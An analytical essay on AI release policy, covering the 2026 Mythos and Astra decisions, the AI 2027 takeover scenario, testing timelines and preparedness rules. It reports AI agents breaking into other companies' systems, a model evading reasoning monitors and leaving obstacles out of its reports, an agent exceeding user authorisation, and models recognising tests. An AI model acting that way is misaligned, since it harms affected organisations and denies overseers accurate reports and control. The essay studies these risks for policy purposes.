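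Alexander doubted that anyone could hold a lead for that long. DeepMind had thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI had thought so too, but a few months after its language model came out, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small companies soon matched its image generator, DALL-E, with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In his view, this research had "just moved everyone forward together" and used up time for no reason. He pointed out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He thought they had probably overreacted, but that change would leave alignment researchers with eight years instead of twenty.

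Saving a lead for later is less useful if the lead shrinks over time. A two-year lead that halves every year is down to about three weeks after five years. Waiting is then better only if one week of slowing down at the end is worth more than 32 weeks of slowing down now. An advocate might reply that this ratio is plausible because dangerous systems are so much more informative. That case is weaker if rushing also speeds up rivals, because the lead then shrinks sooner and the dangerous period arrives earlier for everybody.

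Like the compute argument, the race argument supports building strong models but not selling them. A developer can be ahead in the laboratory without a public product, as Google was in 2021. Selling a product also shows rivals what is possible and gives them model outputs to train on. A careful developer that wanted to keep its lead might therefore keep its best methods and models private, which conflicts with the aim of letting society adapt to AI gradually.

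The lead among AI developers has kept changing. The *Wall Street Journal* described OpenAI as having spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic. After OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, Anthropic struggled to match it, and its growth slowed. Neither company was far enough ahead to stop for two years without falling behind the other, as well as Google and the Chinese developers.

The companies' behaviour as their systems became dangerous is a better test of the argument than any evidence Alexander had in 2023. OpenAI paused some of its training only after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Amodei called on AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities, and that Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's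 prospectus as making clear that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down alone. On his reading, Anthropic plans to use AI to improve AI and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

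## Once a strong model exists, is it safer to release it or hold it back?

Companies that won't slow down unless others do will keep building stronger models, and each time they have to decide who gets to use the new one. Holding back a finished model is less safe than never building it, because the developer still has its weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Thieves can copy the weights, employees can misuse the model, and researchers can use it to build its successor.

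### Dangers that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. At the time, many companies' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release. Testing before sale suits cars and children's toys, because the customer bears most of the risk, but a powerful AI model can also harm people who have never used it.

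METR was worried about theft, misuse by staff, and misbehaviour by the model itself. A criminal who steals the weights can ignore the safeguards the developer planned for customers. A few employees could use a very capable system for their own ends without anyone outside knowing it exists. An AI agent that pursues goals its developers didn't intend could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Testing a model only after months of internal use can't prevent any of this. The worry about misbehaviour was reasonable, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased model.

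METR also noted that training is harder to undo than release. A company can stop its customers' misuse by switching the service off, as Anthropic did with two models on 12 June 2026, on the day the government ordered it to restrict them. But the weights stay worth stealing for as long as they exist. (An open-weight release is the exception, since nobody can recall it.)

METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and monitor it during that use. It also wanted better protection of the weights, published policies that outside experts can examine, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR still thought testing before release was necessary.

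None of this shows that release is safer. A company that sells a model still stores and uses it, so the internal dangers remain and customers add new ones. Release can therefore be safer only if it also reduces some danger. METR mentions public ignorance as one such danger. People who don't know that a model can produce convincing fake photographs will trust photographs too much. But a developer can correct this ignorance without releasing the model, by publishing what it can do.

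### The gap between insiders and everyone else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is associated with a much stronger argument for release. A post in AI Futures Notes, written in mid-2026 and openly tentative, starts from how an AI takeover might happen:

1. A company finishes a model, and the staff and their AI agents use it for AI research.
2. That research produces a more capable successor.
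3. The company releases the successor. If its goals conflict with people's and it is strong enough to take control, it does so.
4. If not, the staff use the successor for research, and the cycle starts again.

The post argues that guarding against catastrophe at release is too late, even though the catastrophe happens afterward, because once AI does most of the research, the model doing it determines its successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, but one of its descendants doesn't kill off humanity until 2030.

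A check just before release might still catch a misaligned successor, but the post argues that this is unlikely. A system that capable may be able to appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. The company will be under pressure to sell something so useful while rivals advance. The system might also escape or be stolen.

The argument therefore depends on the gap between the best internal model and the best public one. If the gap is large, voters, journalists and most officials judge AI by the weaker system, and may not learn that research has sped up until the results are irreversible. The few people who control the stronger system also gain power over everybody else, which is dangerous even if the model obeys them perfectly. Independent safety researchers have to study and work with an outdated model. The post recommends that companies not delay public release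 unless they also slow development and internal use.

How wide the gap is depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay. GPT-4 finished its main training run in August 2022 and reached the public in March 2023, about seven months later. Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos model on 24 February 2026, and the public got a model of the same class on 9 June, fifteen weeks later. Measured in months, the gap does not seem to have grown. But suppose that the public gets each model *L* months after the staff do, and that the length of task a model can handle doubles every *D* months. The staff's best model then handles tasks longer than the public's by a factor of

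2^(*L*/*D*)

With a delay of three and a half months and the recent doubling time of about four months, that factor is 1.8. If AI helped shorten the doubling time to two months, the same delay would give a factor of 3.4, and a doubling time of one month would give 11. A delay that is harmless today could therefore leave the public badly misinformed later, even if nobody decides to be more secretive.

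### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Real gains would be smaller wherever experiments have to wait for chips, but each increase in Claude's share would speed up the work much more when that share is already high.

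OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the model had reached a tier that the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk rules defined roughly as giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

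Zvi Mowshowitz describes the tests behind the rating in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI gave the model the code and logs of its own failed experiments and asked what had gone wrong. It also asked the model to write faster programs for an OpenAI chip and to cut the time needed to train a small language model. The score jumped on that last test. Mowshowitz doesn't think such tests give a complete picture, but he considers them good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

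The dangers OpenAI lists in that document resemble the worry in AI Futures Notes. A model doing research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. The work might pass review and make later models less safe. OpenAI treats this as a risk to monitor, and nobody has shown that it has happened.

The evidence so far supports part of the argument. AI does a growing share of AI research, and the companies doing that research know much more about this than anyone else. The claim that a misaligned research model would pass its goals to its successors is still a conjecture. The concern about power doesn't depend on that claim, because a few people with a much stronger model have an advantage whether or not the model has goals of its own.

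### Release before research

A footnote to the post goes further, proposing that if a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for internal research.

A developer might finish such a model in January and need until April to prepare a safe public version. At present, its researchers can start using the model in January, so slow safety work delays sales but not work on the next model. Under the proposal, they would have to wait until April. Outsiders would get access to the model before it had helped build a stronger one. The developer's researchers could not use a model that was too dangerous to release, so the proposal would partly limit development, although it looks like a policy of openness.

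The proposal also greatly increases the pressure to finish testing, since each month of testing would delay both revenue and research. A company might respond by starting its tests earlier, which would be good, or by lowering its standards. Someone outside the company would have to decide whether a release counted as real. Otherwise, the company could meet the rule with a public version that refused to do AI research, and people would not see the ability that mattered most.

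According to the footnote, internal use may still help developers judge whether a model is aligned, though it would be better to start with lower-stakes work than AI research. This advice seems right, but it is awkward for the proposal because a company could follow it without releasing anything.

The post acknowledges two larger costs of release. The first is that criminals and terrorists get better tools. According to the post, this poses a small risk of global catastrophe for models at the level of Mythos, but the risk could become serious later. The second is that rival developers can use the stronger model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which is called distillation. This shortens timelines and shrinks the leader's advantage, and the post says it may be the biggest cost. Developers could block the use of their models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic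 has begun trying to do. But the better such a block works, the less release spreads power among AI developers.

According to the post, delaying release might also have an indirect benefit, by getting governments and companies used to the idea of delaying internal use and development. The post adds that anyone who supports release delays for that reason should admit it, at least to themselves. Liability for harm could have the opposite effect, because companies that expect to pay for what customers do with a product would hold it back while continuing to use it in their own research.

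### The decisions of 2026

Developers and the US government faced this choice several times in 2026. They mostly chose something between full release and none.

| Model | Limits on access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders only, from 7 April | Mythos 5 replaced it in June, also with restricted access |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public on 9 June, with safeguards; suspended for everyone on 12 June | Back on 1 July; Anthropic had reached version 5.2 by November |
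| GPT-5.6 | Vetted partners only, at the government's request, in June | In production by September; GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public in September, without its strongest hacking abilities | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped the planned release in late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Mythos Preview on the day it announced that it would not sell the model to the public. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme that let companies and open-source groups use the model to search their own software for security flaws. CryptoPotato's *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners and says that Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. By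 Anthropic's account, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security.

The programme began with nearly 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more from over fifteen countries, including power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing whom to help first by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, though it leaves out small organisations.

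In June Anthropic split one model into two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable passes requests on some dangerous subjects to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and sometimes the requests are harmless. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went to the Glasswing defenders. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities, while Anthropic continued to withhold the most dangerous ones. Much of the argument assumes that a developer must either release a model or keep it secret, and this arrangement weakens that assumption as long as the safeguards hold.

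The US government doubted that they would. Three days after the launch, it barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the order was a response to a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. It said the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not check either side's view of the danger.

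The order was unusual because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. AI Futures Notes observes that it may have delayed internal use as well as public release, but it did not bar the company's American staff. For nineteen days, some of the people developing the next Claude models could use the strongest existing ones while the public could not. If the danger is the gap between internal and public access, the order increased that danger.

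Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models for testing, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The crisis produced rules for next time, which is some evidence that institutions learn from releases, though this learning came after the sudden withdrawal of a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use.

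OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The limit appears to have been temporary, because OpenAI was discussing the model's production safeguards by September.

Defenders' access kept growing after that. On 21 August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It also planned to verify more security professionals so they could use Claude with fewer restrictions.

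### Astra and the version that never came out

OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to what METR had recommended. The company limited its own use of the model before selling it to anyone. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its behaviour during training and testing.

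On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. In one test it found two such flaws that nobody had set it to find. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of GPT-6 Astra could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security but would not write attack programs. OpenAI gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

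OpenAI's tests of these limits gave encouraging but incomplete results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve, not counting the separate filters that OpenAI places around the model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. A model can also produce such results by recognising that it is being tested, and Mowshowitz considers Astra highly aware of evaluations.

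OpenAI dropped the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's own standard for keeping to what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, nearly two months later. OpenAI lost some sales, but the delay did not stop it from competing.

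It is less clear whether the replacement fixed the fault. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled version, so the results don't show how much it improved on the cancelled version. The case does show that a company can refuse one release over misleading reports and approve the next with a related weakness.

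Cancelling a release also protects only customers. An agent that goes beyond its instructions may be more dangerous inside OpenAI, near the code and computers that produce the next model, than working on a customer's spreadsheet. METR's concern applies to GPT-6.1 Astra whether or not anyone outside OpenAI ever used it.

### What waiting costs, and who pays

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, criticised the June restrictions on economic grounds. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 June, Ball argues that companies earn back much of the enormous cost of a leading model in the few months after its release. Rivals then catch up and profits shrink, so each week of delay uses up some of that time. He adds that companies build data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve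 about 100 approved firms.

If a model earned all its income evenly over six months, a nineteen-day suspension would cost about a tenth of that income. A fifteen-week wait, the time between internal use of Mythos and the launch of Fable, would cost more than half. The actual loss would be smaller because older models keep selling in the meantime. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the quarter after the suspension, so it could evidently afford both delays.

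The earning period lasts until rivals catch up. If one company waits three months and the others don't, it loses three months at the top of the market. If a rule makes them all wait, each still gets about the same time in front, only later. Ball's argument is therefore a strong objection to delaying one company, as the Fable order did, but a weaker one to delaying every developer, including the foreign and open-weight developers who are hardest to cover.

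A company that loses money every week it holds back a model has a reason to rush its tests or argue that a warning sign is minor. It also has a reason to start testing while the model is still in training, as METR asked. Fixed deadlines and outside testers would make early testing more likely, but neither would remove the temptation to rush or downplay warning signs.

Ball's point also strengthens the warning about internal use. A developer that can't sell a model can still get value from it by using it to help develop the next one. It can also use the chips that would have served customers for research. Restricting only sales may therefore lower revenue while speeding up the successor, at least for a few months.

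Over several years the effect could reverse. If investors came to expect that only a hundred firms would ever get the best models, they would fund fewer data centres, and development would slow. Ball presents the slowdown as damage to the economy. People who think AI is advancing too fast could accept his prediction but would call the slowdown a benefit.

### Which dangers release increases, and when

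Release does not push every danger in the same direction, and some effects change with time.

| Danger | First weeks and months after release | One to five years later | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Increases | Unclear | Whether safeguards hold, and how quickly defenders use the model |
| Loss of control | Little change at present levels of ability | Unclear; scrutiny reduces it and faster research by rivals increases it | Whether outsiders act on what they learn |
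| Concentration of power | Decreases | Decreases, unless the company keeps much stronger models to itself | How much of the model's ability reaches the public |

AI Futures Notes reaches a similar view of misuse. It expects delay to help for weeks or months, leaves the effect over the next few years open, and concludes that delay probably makes things worse in the long run. By then, the greatest danger may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents, and a society's general ability to manage AI would matter more than particular defences.

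The kind of misuse matters too. Defending people against a new disease is harder than repairing software, which is a reason for more caution about biology. But a model can refuse to help design a pathogen while hindering few of the people who protect the public. Refusal works less well for hacking, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. The request that apparently led to the Fable order was to read some code and fix its flaws, which careful programmers ask for every day.

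The post also describes the best case for holding back. A company could always keep its public models somewhat behind the frontier and give defenders the stronger ones, so that they had a permanent head start. Against human attackers, this may be the best policy available. It would cost a lot of revenue, and the company could never let its public models catch up all at once, because a large release after years of restraint would surprise the people the policy was meant to protect.

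The effect of release on loss of control is the hardest to judge. Release helps only if outsiders notice something, object, and persuade companies or governments to change course. The harm from faster research by rivals requires none of those steps. AI Futures Notes still guesses that the benefits of release are larger, but says this view could easily change. One reader replied to the post that if the main danger is an internal model, slowing development and internal use would help much more than any choice of release date.

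### What the Mythos case could settle

Mythos Preview is the best test so far because Anthropic held the model back for a stated purpose, gave it to a known group, and released a related model a few weeks later. The question is whether the defenders' head start was worth the benefits the rest of society missed.

Glasswing partners could answer much of this question by recording, for each serious flaw, when somebody found it, when the software's maker repaired it, and when most users installed the repair. Holding Mythos back worked if most repairs were installed before attackers had an equally strong model. Otherwise, the delay gave partners little more than a list of flaws. Open-weight models probably needed four to seven months to reach the April level, so the period in which holding Mythos back helps has ended or soon will.

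Nobody knows yet how many of those flaws other people could have found without Mythos. Researchers could test this by giving older public models the same code, without telling them where to look, and counting the flaws they find. If the models found many, restricting Mythos would have hidden little from attackers while leaving defenders outside the programme worse off. If they found few, the restriction would have protected people from attacks that were otherwise out of reach.

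Anthropic has the evidence about the gap between internal and public access. Its staff had an early version of Mythos for six weeks before Glasswing began and fifteen weeks before Fable came out. The company could publish how much of the work on Mythos 5 the earlier model did and how much time it saved, preferably from a trial that gave the model to a randomly chosen group of researchers. If research went 5 per cent faster, the gap did little harm in those weeks. If it went twice as fast, the public lacked the most important fact about the model, and the case for releasing a model before using it for internal research becomes much stronger.

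Engadget reported that the announcement of Mythos seemed to make the Trump administration rethink its position on AI regulation, and a draft executive order would have let the government warn critical institutions about flaws before a model's release. Trump and the industry objected, and the White House postponed the signing. All this happened before anyone could buy a model of that class. Publishing the facts and giving a few defenders access was apparently enough to alarm officials, which counts against the view that limited access misses most of the benefit to public understanding. It did not produce a binding rule that month, but full release might not have either.

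Even complete answers would be about hacking, where defenders can fix a flaw once someone points it out. They would be of little use in judging a model that helps make a biological weapon, where there may be no quick fix, or one capable enough to mislead its testers. For a model that could mislead its testers, the important records would be those from the months before release, which only the developer keeps at present.

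## Does the safety argument decide when companies release?

OpenAI says it releases models one after another so that society can adapt and the company can learn. If those reasons govern its decisions, they should sometimes delay a launch. Scott Alexander proposed a test of this in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He wrote that a company with those aims would release one AI system, wait until society had fully adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next.

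OpenAI had not waited for society to adapt between releases. It released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023. Alexander expected GPT-4 within months, and it came out in March. He thought nobody believed that society had even partly adapted to these systems. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do lots of research in secret and then release everything at once.

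Taken literally, the test is too strict. Schools are still working out what to do about ChatGPT four years later, and no company would wait that long. Under a fairer version, a developer would name what it hopes to learn from a release and hold back the next model until it has learned it. OpenAI would have had trouble passing that version too. GPT-4 finished its main training about three months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's users could influence only the finishing stages of GPT-4 and its safeguards.

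Waiting also makes each step bigger unless development slows down. Epoch AI's index of AI capability rose by about 16 points a year in 2025 and 2026. At that pace, a company that releases its best model every three months raises the public frontier by four points each time, while one that waits a year raises it by 16. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's models differ so little from one another (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Because a company can combine long waits with small steps only by developing more slowly, Alexander's test of releases is in effect a test of the pace of development.

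### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, came closest to Alexander's schedule, and it happened before the company had anything to sell. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It let a few journalists try a demonstration of the largest version and released the other three over the following nine months.

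| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI did or reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Explained its fears about misuse |
| Early May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with outside researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported a survey in which 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles |
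| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Reported no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full model |

Between stages, OpenAI watched public online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence that anyone had carried it out. It also worked with researchers at four institutions. A terrorism research group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI built a program that recognised the full model's writing about 95 per cent of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone.

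A Cornell survey directly affected the schedule. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. The researchers relied on private access, so the public release of the smaller versions had little to do with the result.

GPT-2 is therefore a case of a company basing a release date on evidence, but the conditions made it easy to wait. OpenAI earned nothing from the model, so it lost little by waiting except goodwill. Some researchers called the warnings a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter asking for the full release. All four versions existed from the start, so the company was deciding when to release a finished model, not what to build next. Rivals were also catching up. In August, two researchers from Brown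 University published their own copy of the full-size model, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original.

### Who has to prove what

In its 2025 essay on safety, OpenAI presented its 2019 release of GPT-2 as an example of the caution that makes sense if AGI will arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the discussions about the release, disagreed, replying on X that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. According to Nolan, he pointed out that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. He wrote that none of the caution depended on thinking of AGI as a jump.

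The history mattered to Brundage because he thought OpenAI was using it in the essay to set up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

His worry is clearest when there is little evidence. One company might release a model unless tests show that it is dangerous, while another might wait until tests give decent evidence that it is safe. In February 2019 nobody had much evidence either way about GPT-2, so the first company would have published the full model immediately and the second would have done roughly what OpenAI did. By November both would have published it. The nine-month delay made little difference because GPT-2 was weak, but a similar delay would matter a great deal for a model that might do severe harm in its first month.

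Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in his response to the essay. GPT-2 proved harmless, but he argued that people know this only in hindsight, and that gradual release is a way to test such a guess while the developer can still turn the model off. He worried that a company that remembers the episode as embarrassing will wait for visible harm before it acts. If AI keeps improving exponentially, by then it will be too late. He thought a developer could release models far more aggressively if it kept the weights to itself, since it would have better options if something went wrong. (GPT-2's weights were public, so OpenAI could not have recalled any stage, which was a good reason to start with the smallest.)

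Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI was wrong to judge a release only by what the released model does. A company that launches every model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same. A developer that looked only at tests of the model would miss this harm.

Trager criticised the essay for leaving out staged deployment, in which a small group tries a model before everyone else. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI said in the essay that it might limit some future models to trusted users. But it presented this as an exception for unusually risky systems, whereas in 2019 it had planned a limited release from the start.

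### What the written rules require

OpenAI has made several promises to slow down if things become dangerous. In its charter, it promised to stop competing with any other careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Alexander welcomed the clause but asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even, or whether the other project was careful enough. Altman wrote in 2026 that he expected periods when OpenAI and others would have to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", again without saying how anyone would recognise one.

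OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most specific rules. It covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a person with basic training real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a person |
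| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person |
| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

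OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt further development until it has specified what counts as adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Outside organisations test the model's dangerous abilities only if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted, and "when available and feasible".

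These rules can stop a release, so they do more than describe what OpenAI would do anyway. But they reflect almost none of the stated purposes of iterative deployment. The framework does not require OpenAI to learn from one model, or to give the public time to adapt to it, before releasing the next. It also covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. That excludes slow social effects, which are best studied through real-world use, and would have excluded the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. OpenAI handles such problems through other policies.

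In a footnote to the framework, OpenAI writes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has suffered that harm. This limits the case for learning from release. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that it now releases better models more often than ever, and concludes that it needs automated tests that can keep up. It could instead have released models less often so that slower tests could keep up.

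The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards for a particular danger if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level for that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

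Relaxing safeguards because a rival has weaker ones is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a rival sells a model that will write attack software for anyone, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people, since attackers can use the rival's. The reasoning fails for a model that might escape by itself. If two companies' models each have a 1 per cent chance a year of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent, and one company's carelessness doesn't reduce the risk from the other's model. The condition about overall risk ought to rule out relaxing safeguards in that case, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition holds. Being more careful than the least careful competitor may also be an easy standard to meet.

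In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The framework's strictest rule became relevant ten weeks later, after a warning that Astra might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI partly halted work on Astra, which shows that the threshold affected its decisions. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting it. Until then, nobody had written down what safeguards a Critical model needed. A company that sets such a standard while a finished product awaits release has a strong reason to choose one the product can meet.

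### How long outside testers get

If safety decides when companies release models, testers should get more time as models become more dangerous. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what companies and testers have disclosed about how long testing took. Chen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results, and many releases are missing because nobody published their testing times.

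| Model | Release | Time that outside testers had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two and a half months, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR: 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks |
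| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research: less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI: 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI: three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks: 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only GPT-4o clearly meets that standard. GPT-5 came close, since METR received a first version exactly four weeks before the launch, but METR's evaluation took three weeks.

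The testing periods show no sign of getting longer as models become more capable. This may be partly justified, since testers can reuse their tools from one model to the next and a small update needs less testing than a new system. But longer tasks take longer to test. If a model could work alone for a week, testers with eight days could watch it finish one week-long task but would not have time to repeat it.

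The release schedule leaves little time for learning either. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April, and Fable 5 on 9 June. The gaps were 56, 73, 61 and 63 days, and some were shorter counting models released in between, such as Opus 4.8. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 only 45 days after Sonnet 4.5 reached the public. In the clearest example of a lesson carrying over, OpenAI took about four months to go from the flattering GPT-4o to a less flattering GPT-5, and Anthropic released three models in slightly more time than that.

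Such regular gaps would be expected if training cycles and competition set the release dates. If safety findings had set them, an alarming result would occasionally have caused a long gap. Perhaps there were no alarming results in those months, but Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work involving models that could run code or reach the internet, and moved it into more isolated environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August the company said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold (Free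 Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). That run started ten days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there," meaning until their training runs met the new requirements. This is close to what Alexander had asked for in 2023, because work could resume once it met a standard, not on a set date. But OpenAI adopted the rule because of an accident inside the company, not because of anything it learned from a released product.

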